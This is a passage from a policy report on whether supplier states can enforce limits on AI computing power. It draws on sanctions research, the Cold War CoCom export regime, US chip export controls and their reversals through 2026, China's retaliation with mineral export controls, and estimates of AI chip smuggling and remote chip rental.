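If such a state exports oil, unilateral sanctions on that oil may have little effect, because it can sell to someone else. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions succeeded less often against autocracies (28 percent) than against democracies (47 percent), though the statistical support for this difference was modest. But several wealthy chip buyers rely on the United States for weapons and defense. They resemble the dependent states that Miller thinks a credible threat can still stop, if they had not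 expected it.

If the coalition has to use sanctions, Hufbauer and colleagues would advise imposing them quickly and at full strength, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its people. But it would be much better to act before the sale, when suppliers could refuse to ship large numbers of chips until the buyer accepts the limit and agrees to inspections. The case for acting before the sale rests more on timing than on sanctions data, which makes it one of the safer conclusions about wealthy holdouts.

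### A great power with its own chip industry

China is the obvious great power outside a coalition of today's supplier states. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that sanctions work less well against very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic. Only nine of the cases in which the sender and target had antagonistic relations succeeded, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it.

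In the median case studied by Hufbauer and colleagues, the economy of the country imposing sanctions was about 105 times the size of the target's. They found that the odds of success changed little when the ratio was ten or less, but few of their cases resemble a contest between the United States and China. Any success rate for sanctions on an economy as large as China's would be based on only a few examples.

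The cost of sanctions to the target may matter more than the target's size. When the sender wanted a major nonmilitary policy change, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 5.5 percent of its national income, and failed ones cost 0.7 percent. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so 5.5 percent would be more than $1 trillion. Losing access to foreign AI chips probably costs China much less than that today. The cost would grow if AI came to produce a large share of the world's output, but so would the reward for ignoring the limit.

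Pape doubts that higher costs would help much. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policies, and that modern governments are good at finding substitutes. Iraq lost 48 percent of its national income to sanctions for over five years and still did not give in. After recoding the cases, Pape found no significant relationship between economic loss and success. But with only five clear successes, the test would have trouble finding a relationship even if there were one.

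The research gives little reason to think that an embargo alone would make China accept a limit it opposed. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend adding rewards when the stakes are high for both sides, and cite Libya, which gave up its weapons programs in return for the end of sanctions. This approach is closer to the bargain Goldstein and Salib want than to an ultimatum. Without a bargain, an embargo would have to work by denying China the chips it needs to exceed the limit. If a country can make some of its own chips, an embargo can slow it for a time but perhaps not stop it.

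The closest precedent for suppliers withholding a critical good from a great power is the oil embargo of 1973, when Arab states tried to make the United States and the Netherlands change their policies toward Israel. Hufbauer and colleagues originally counted it as a success, but Pape counted it as a failure because neither country changed its policy and the Arab states gave up. The United States could produce much of its own oil and buy more from other countries. China also makes some of its own chips, but it would have far fewer other sellers.

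## Whether the supplier states can act together and hold their policy

A country that depends on a few suppliers is constrained only while all of them refuse to sell. During the Cold War, Western governments jointly restricted exports for more than forty years through a committee that was not based on a treaty. Their record on AI chips covers four years, and American policy has already changed direction twice. Both efforts aimed to hold back a rival, so they are evidence of how well suppliers cooperate, not of how compute limits themselves would work.

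### CoCom

The United States and several Western European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists of goods that members agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet Union, China and their allies. One covered weapons, another covered nuclear items, and the longest covered industrial goods with military uses.

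Every CoCom member had to agree before an item went on a list or an exception was granted. A government whose company wanted to sell a listed machine took the case to Paris, where any other member could object. CoCom had no inspectors and could not punish anyone. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licenses and prosecuted its own companies. That makes CoCom the best historical match for decentralized enforcement, although its members set the rules together.

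CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, set its control lists by unanimous agreement. This rule kept the members together, but it limited the lists to what the least willing member would accept. During the Korean War, the United States got the other members to agree to restrict exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the others followed.

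In 1982 President Reagan used sanctions to try to stop European companies from making equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline under American licenses. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies in honoring the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months.

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules took place between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. Because the rules forbade the sale, Toshiba Machine described the machines to Japanese licensing officials as a simpler model.

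CoCom learned of the sale only when a former employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom at the end of 1985. Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the story became public only in 1987. A Norwegian police inquiry then found that companies in several other member states had made similar sales.

A Japanese court gave two executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,000. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barring both parent companies from federal contracts for the same period. CoCom had relied on each government to police companies whose exports that government also wanted to promote, and the penalty that companies feared came from the United States, the member with the largest market. How much the machines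 helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also keeps common lists, but its members cannot veto one another's sales. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that Wassenaar is little use against China because adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years even when things go well. Wassenaar's founding document also says it will not be directed against any state or group of states.

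### Matching the American controls of 2022

The United States acted alone when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. An American official admitted to Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined. American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research immediately lost Chinese orders that their Japanese rivals could still take.

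Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an understanding with Washington early in 2023. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and a Dutch licensing rule took effect in September, eleven months after the American one. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy equipment, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. A coalition enforcing a compute limit would want all its members' export bans to start on the same day, as the import bans in the Montreal Protocol did.

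Most allies could not have copied the American rules exactly. CSIS compares their laws and finds several American powers that they mostly lack:

- **The Foreign Direct Product Rule** extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. No ally has a meaningful equivalent.
- **The Entity List** blocks sales to named organizations. The European Union has nothing like it outside its sanctions law, and Japan's list covers only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
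- **The US Persons Rule** restricts what American citizens and companies may do to help Chinese chipmakers, even when no American product is involved.

Allies can require licenses for particular goods. The Netherlands does so under an EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted items on public security grounds, and Japan does so under a 1949 trade law. CSIS concludes that allies' weak laws explain only part of the gap between their controls and those of the US, and that allies also differ from Washington in how much they can enforce and how strict they want to be. Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own restricted list in June 2025, which shows that at least one ally was able to do more when it chose to.

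Supplier states' willingness to act is a harder problem than the legal gap, which a compute agreement could close fairly easily. Parliaments would pass new export laws when they ratified the agreement, and those laws would only have to cover listed goods going to non-parties.

The United States has filled the gap by extending its export controls to more goods made abroad. Its December 2024 rules covered foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip of American origin, which CSIS thinks includes effectively every chip in the world. The rules exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

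### A cap on national chip stocks

The nearest any government has come to a worldwide compute cap is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, wrote it as a licensing rule, with no negotiation over the numbers. It sorted the world into three tiers:

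- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely.
- **Countries under American arms embargoes**, including China and Russia, could buy almost none.
- **All other countries**, including Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, had the national allowance of about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

Countries and companies could get more chips by accepting American conditions. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allowance. A company based in a capped country could, if it met security requirements, build up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027 without counting toward the country's cap. Approved cloud companies from top-tier countries could put up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one capped country. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each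 buyer, did not count toward the cap.

The allowance would have enforced only a high ceiling on training runs. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s take about 14 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but about a year and a half to reach the 10^27 that Aguirre proposes. An approved company with 320,000 H100s could do the larger run in about three months. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not stop anyone from training such a model. It put no limit on the United States.

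When BIS (2025) published the rule, it gave companies 120 days to prepare, so most of the rule would have applied from 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). The Trump administration called the requirements burdensome, and industry and allied governments had also protested.

The rule then formally remained in the regulations for eighteen months. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes uncertainty about which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance. BIS never fully developed the replacement it had promised. On 19 November 2026, it formally removed most of the rule, including the caps and the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product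 Rule for AI chips.

Since nobody enforced the caps, they provide no evidence about smuggling, or about whether capped countries would have accepted American conditions to get more chips. But they show that one supplier can set a limit for most of the world without anyone else's consent, and that its next president can drop the limit within four months. A treaty would be somewhat harder to abandon, though an American president can usually withdraw from one. CoCom lasted through ten American presidencies without a treaty, and its members' agreement about the threat probably mattered more than its legal form.

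### Two changes of direction

Washington has been about as changeable toward China itself.

| Date | Measure | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| July–September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch equipment controls take effect | Tighter |
| October 2023 | US adds the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
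| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 companies to the Entity List | Tighter |
| April 2025 | US requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | US agrees to license the H20, for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | US approves sales of the more capable H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | US restricts rented computing power and shipments to five countries where it fears diversion | Tighter |

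Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the export rules of October 2023, but selling it to China went from legal to blocked to legal again in about four months. A Chinese company planning a data center over several years could not have relied on either the ban or the permission.

BIS normally writes export controls, but BIS (2026) announced that the November 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group calls this a coup by Treasury Secretary Bessent against the Commerce Department. Commerce had reportedly paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November.

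Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after press reports linked him to a Megaspeed executive. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and it did. The newspaper also quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, as saying that Beijing recognizes that American agencies have "different practices" and is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. Patience is sensible when American policy depends on which department has the president's attention. Beijing also has reason not to concede anything, since a different department may prevail next month.

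These swings have large effects. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen America's lead over China in available computing power from six times to twelve times in 2027 alone. It thinks a "muddled path" is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either strict enforcement or consistent selling. China would keep building its own chips whichever policy Washington followed.

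### What each supplier gains by selling

A supplier's best moment to sell is when the others refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that two supplier states make competing products and an excluded country would pay 12 for them:

- If both sell, each earns 6.
- If both refuse, the embargo works, and each values that at 8.
- If only one refuses, the embargo fails. The one that refused gets nothing and the other earns 12.

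Both would rather refuse together than sell together, but each does better still by selling while the other refuses.

With a penalty of 5 for selling, selling alone is worth 7, less than the 8 each state gets if both refuse, so each refuses if it trusts the other to refuse. But if it expects the other to sell, selling is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, so mistrust can still end the embargo. The penalty must exceed 6 for refusing to be better whatever the other state does.

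The risk of undercutting is greatest where companies in different countries make substitutes for each other, as Japanese and American firms do in etching equipment and Korean and American firms do in memory. The risk does not arise with EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor.

The conflict between alliance and revenue is most visible in **the Netherlands**. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The company sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate 20 percent of a year's sales is more than €9 billion. Refusing to sell to China now costs ASML less than it used to, because the AI boom has brought it so many other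 orders. A fall in AI investment would make Chinese customers more valuable again, which might make it harder for a coalition to maintain its restrictions.

**Japan** also has an economic interest in trade with China. Tokyo Electron, its largest chip equipment maker, earned about 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025. Japanese carmakers need Chinese minerals, and Toyota reportedly warned officials in 2024 that Beijing might cut off the supply if Japan tightened its chip export controls.

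**South Korea's** Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China, using equipment that needs American permission. In 2025 the United States announced that it would end their open-ended permission, then replaced it with annual approvals. The South Korean government therefore has to worry about both China, which could obstruct the factories, and the United States, which could cut off their equipment.

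Taiwan depends most on American protection and has generally done what Washington asked. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024 after the Commerce Department told it to.

The suppliers' dependence on Washington works like the penalty in the example. It can keep them in the embargo, and it probably does for Taiwan and South Korea. But the penalty exists only while Washington wants the embargo. If an American president decided to sell, as one did in 2025, nobody would be left to punish the others for selling too. Washington also has a weaker case for asking the Dutch to give up selling chipmaking machines while it licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

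### The bills before Congress

In April 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to force allies to match American controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would extend controls to more of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser features than EUV machines do. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own.

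Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A ban on servicing could therefore gradually degrade a holdout's existing factories, which a ban on new sales would leave in place. Suppliers enforcing a compute limit would then have some power over machines they had already sold.

The Dutch government and parliament have both objected to the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that the bill might end ASML's business in China. A foreign ministry spokesperson had already called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament warned Congress the bill might undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect. Two days later, Prime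 Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

European governments won a similar argument in 1982. The Dutch government is in a weaker position now, because ASML's machines contain essential American parts, including a light source made in San Diego. Its objection is mostly about who decides, so a compute agreement that the Netherlands had negotiated and signed would address it, although ASML would lose the same sales.

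Two other bills would accompany the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add three such measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

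Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. None of the three bills had become law by 5 December, and the H200 would remain available case by case even if they passed.

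A statute would make the American threat steadier, because a president could not trade it away for a share of Nvidia's revenue. But it could also weaken an American promise to sell China chips in return for a limit on training. If Congress bars the sale of Blackwell chips until the middle of 2028, a president may need its approval before offering them. The bargain that Goldstein and Salib want would work better if the law set the conditions China must meet for the ban to end.

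### China's retaliation

China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military electronics, and about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for US chip controls issued that month.

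Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals go into strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses for exports of seven of them, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop production for lack of magnets. In July the United States lifted its brief restriction on chip design software, after talks in which China agreed to speed up its licenses.

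In October 2025 China greatly expanded its export controls, adding more metals and claiming authority over foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, an approach similar to the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. It also said it would judge license applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips.

Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing requirement. The threat of the October controls led the United States to suspend a rule it had adopted only weeks earlier, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

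The truce has survived the November 2026 chip rule so far. On 9 November China extended the suspension of its rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, nine days after Washington released the rule, China extended the pause on its mineral ban. Reports differ on when that pause now ends. The Straits Times describes the date as in line with the rest of the truce, while Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives 27 January.

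Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The MATCH Act or the Blackwell ban might be such a step. An American investigation of Chinese overcapacity, due to finish by the end of the year, could also lead to new tariffs.

China can also target the smaller suppliers one at a time. When the Netherlands began to align with American policy, China's ambassador there warned that "China won't just swallow this". In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The dispute was over the management of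 one company, not export controls, but it shows how quickly a supplier state's own industries can put it under pressure.

A coalition that excluded China would need stockpiles of these minerals, other sources, and a way to compensate any member China punished. CoCom did not have this problem, because its members bought little from the Soviet bloc that they could not get elsewhere. If China joined the coalition, as MIRI proposes, the remaining holdouts would have nothing comparable to withhold.

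### What a holdout could believe

Suppliers have been steadiest about EUV machines. ASML has never shipped one to China, and the Dutch government has refused to license them since 2019, through two changes of president in Washington and several Dutch governments. This policy has been easier to maintain because only one company makes the machines, only one government has to refuse, and ASML lost expected sales rather than existing ones. The threat to withhold EUV machines from a holdout is therefore credible.

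The threat to withhold finished chips is much less convincing. The US government tightened its controls for more than two years, loosened them for most of the next two, and then tightened them again. A government deciding whether to join a compute limit could reasonably expect any ban on chip sales to weaken within a few years, especially if it could withhold minerals or Nvidia was lobbying on its behalf. The pending bills would help, but the Blackwell ban might last only 18 months, and some proposed limits would need to last decades.

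There is even less reason to believe a promise of supply. The United States has never offered chips in return for restraint in AI and then kept to the terms, so China has no example to judge by. The closest precedent is the truce, which both sides have mostly observed, although China's Commerce Ministry says that the November rule violates what the two presidents agreed. The two countries have now renewed the truce for only two months, while a large data center takes a year or more to build. A country that gave up its own chip program in return for foreign supply would need to count on that supply for much longer.

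## How chips and computing power reach barred users

Since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese companies have got around the restrictions in three ways. Smugglers have brought chips into China. Companies based in China, or front companies acting for them, have installed chips in data centers in other countries. Chinese developers have rented time on chips owned by others abroad, which they use over the internet.

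Suppliers have much less power over some of these chips than others. Once a chip is inside China, American and Taiwanese officials can do nothing about it. A chip in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, so the government there could inspect or close the data center. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer the same day.

All the evidence on these routes comes from controls that the United States adopted to hold back a rival. But a country that refused to join a compute limit could use the same routes, so this evidence is more directly relevant than most evidence from treaties and sanctions.

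### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers infer the number from court cases, press reports and sellers' advertisements. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that people linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). The actual number was probably higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

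The 2025 study repeatedly simulated two kinds of smuggling, each time drawing random values for uncertain inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. In the first kind, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large lots from server makers, and send some of the chips to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, but the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent.

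Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate through 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China. For the diversion estimate, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

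A simplified calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose half of the 282,000 allegedly smuggled chips reached China, and that these 141,000 chips are a quarter of all those smuggled there. The total is then 564,000. If they are only a tenth, the total is 1.4 million, and if they are 80 percent, it is about 176,000. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its central estimate depends heavily on this rate, which nobody can check.

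| Estimate | Years | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000–1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000–1.09 million |

These figures count physical chips, many of them newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement gives less support than it seems to. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the same study. The estimates also draw on many of the same newspaper investigations.

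Smuggling seems to increase when the rules tighten. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. A country that a coalition cut off completely would probably try harder to smuggle chips than China has, because China could still buy some legally.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

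Two cases account for nearly 90% of the chips on Epoch AI's list, and no court had decided either case when Epoch AI published the list in April 2026.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several employees, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was passing it on to China. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest they think at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived, so Epoch AI counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion as having reached China.

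Firmer evidence exists only for much smaller quantities. A plea deal in the case of Hao Global, an American company, is evidence that 1,776 chips reached China, about 0.25% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Singapore has charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million that authorities suspect them of diverting. American export controls are not law in Singapore, so the case depends on whether the buyers deceived their suppliers. A compute agreement could simplify such cases by requiring every member to make diversion itself a crime.

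Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the second of the two large cases. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They might be in China, in storage, or at a site that the inventory left out. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

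Megaspeed said on 15 November 2026 that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department has since put the company on the Entity List. To list a company, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American interests, a lower standard than proof in court. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation.

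Megaspeed rents out computing power, so any Chinese customers could have used the 86,000 processors that nobody thinks are missing. That would have involved no smuggling, and it was generally legal until November 2026.

### Why renting was legal

American export law was written for things that cross borders. In 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. So a company could need a license to ship a chip to Shanghai but none to let a customer in Shanghai remotely use the same chip in Johor, Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

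Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The requirement covered chips for Chinese companies' own data centers abroad. But in January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of it into its tiered rule on AI chips, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. Exporters began to ask whether they still needed the license.

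The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued at the end of May 2026, let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies while an earlier rule went unenforced.

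Renting is especially useful for training, because a training run needs its chips only for a limited time. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Dividing the size of the run by the combined speed of the chips gives the time it takes:

| Chips | Size of training run | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | About five years |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | About 290 days |
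| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | About 29 days |

Scher and colleagues give a figure of two years for 16 chips, which implies that each chip runs about two and a half times as fast, close to its full rated speed.

A customer who rents 100,000 chips for a month can finish a 10^26 FLOP run and leave with the model. Ending the rental can prevent this only if the owner or a regulator notices the run before it finishes. Larger rentals leave less time to notice because the same run finishes sooner on more chips.

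### The rule of 16 November 2026

The United States closed much of this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50). The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. As of early December, it had been in force too briefly for there to be any evidence of how well it works.

The rule's main innovation is to control chips by who uses them as well as who owns them. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

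The license requirement continues to apply after the sale. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later starts providing large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then get a license. A compute limit would need a similar provision, since nobody can know at the time of sale who will use a chip three years later.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 38 days for one of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft. The rule would therefore be quite strict for enforcing a high compute limit but nearly useless for enforcing MIRI's.

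The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources and balance their workloads as one system. To learn how much computing power one customer rents from unrelated companies, a regulator would have to combine those companies' records.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. But these systems can run on the same chips that train large models, so the exemption will be safe only if data center operators know what their customers are computing.

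Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor applies for a license, but both need one to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

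Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those without one by then face "future export restrictions". In 90 days, a customer renting 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP. BIS gave qualifying shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period and is accepting public comments until 19 January.

In the rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. This resembles Trager and colleagues' idea of making enforcement a condition of membership, except that a single supplier, the United States, decides which countries have failed.

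Other parts of the rule make it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories.

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company. That seems right if BIS enforces the rule, because customers of a blacklisted cloud provider can switch to another. However, Morrison Foerster warns that some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

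### How much diversion an embargo can survive

Suppose a holdout has 100,000 chips when the embargo begins and loses 15 percent of its stock each year to failures. With no new chips, it has 85,000 after one year, about 72,000 after two, and about 44,000 after five. If 15,000 diverted chips arrive every year, the stock stays at 100,000.

If diverted chips arrive at a constant rate, a stock of any size moves toward the yearly inflow divided by the fraction of chips lost each year. If the suppliers halved the inflow to 7,500 chips a year, the holdout would still have about 72,000 after five years and would eventually settle at around 50,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. At that rate, a country could eventually maintain nearly 1.9 million chips without making or legally buying any.

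The loss rate is an assumption. If only 5 percent of the chips failed each year, 5,000 diverted chips a year would keep a stock of 100,000 steady, so a holdout that looked after its hardware would need to smuggle fewer.

Better algorithms can substitute for new chips. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, they would more than make up for losing 15 percent of the chips each year, even if the embargo stopped all smuggling.

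Many smuggled chips went to separate buyers in small lots, so a large total does not necessarily mean a large cluster. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If one project could use all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, it could reach 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling Aguirre proposes, in about six weeks. Lots of 200 or 300 are much too small for a run of that size unless a government gathered the chips together, but they are more than enough to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

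The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations are more worrying because each involves more than 100,000 H100-equivalents that passed through a single company. Investigators also have the best chance of finding cases this large, so a coalition with limited resources should probably devote most of them to investigating large orders.

### Keeping track of chips

The simplest countermeasure is a record of who owns each chip. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip, which BIS could do under existing law. The November rule takes a first step by requiring reports on shipments to American companies in the five listed countries, but within the licensing requirement, only the exemption for those companies depends on such reports. The rule falls far short of the international registry that Sastry and colleagues describe.

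The allegation against Megaspeed rests on a comparison between import records and an inventory. A registry with regular inspections would include the same comparison for every large buyer, and it would have revealed the discrepancy long before it reached 50,000 processors. A registry would not show where the missing chips went, and its reliability would depend on the inspections used to check it.

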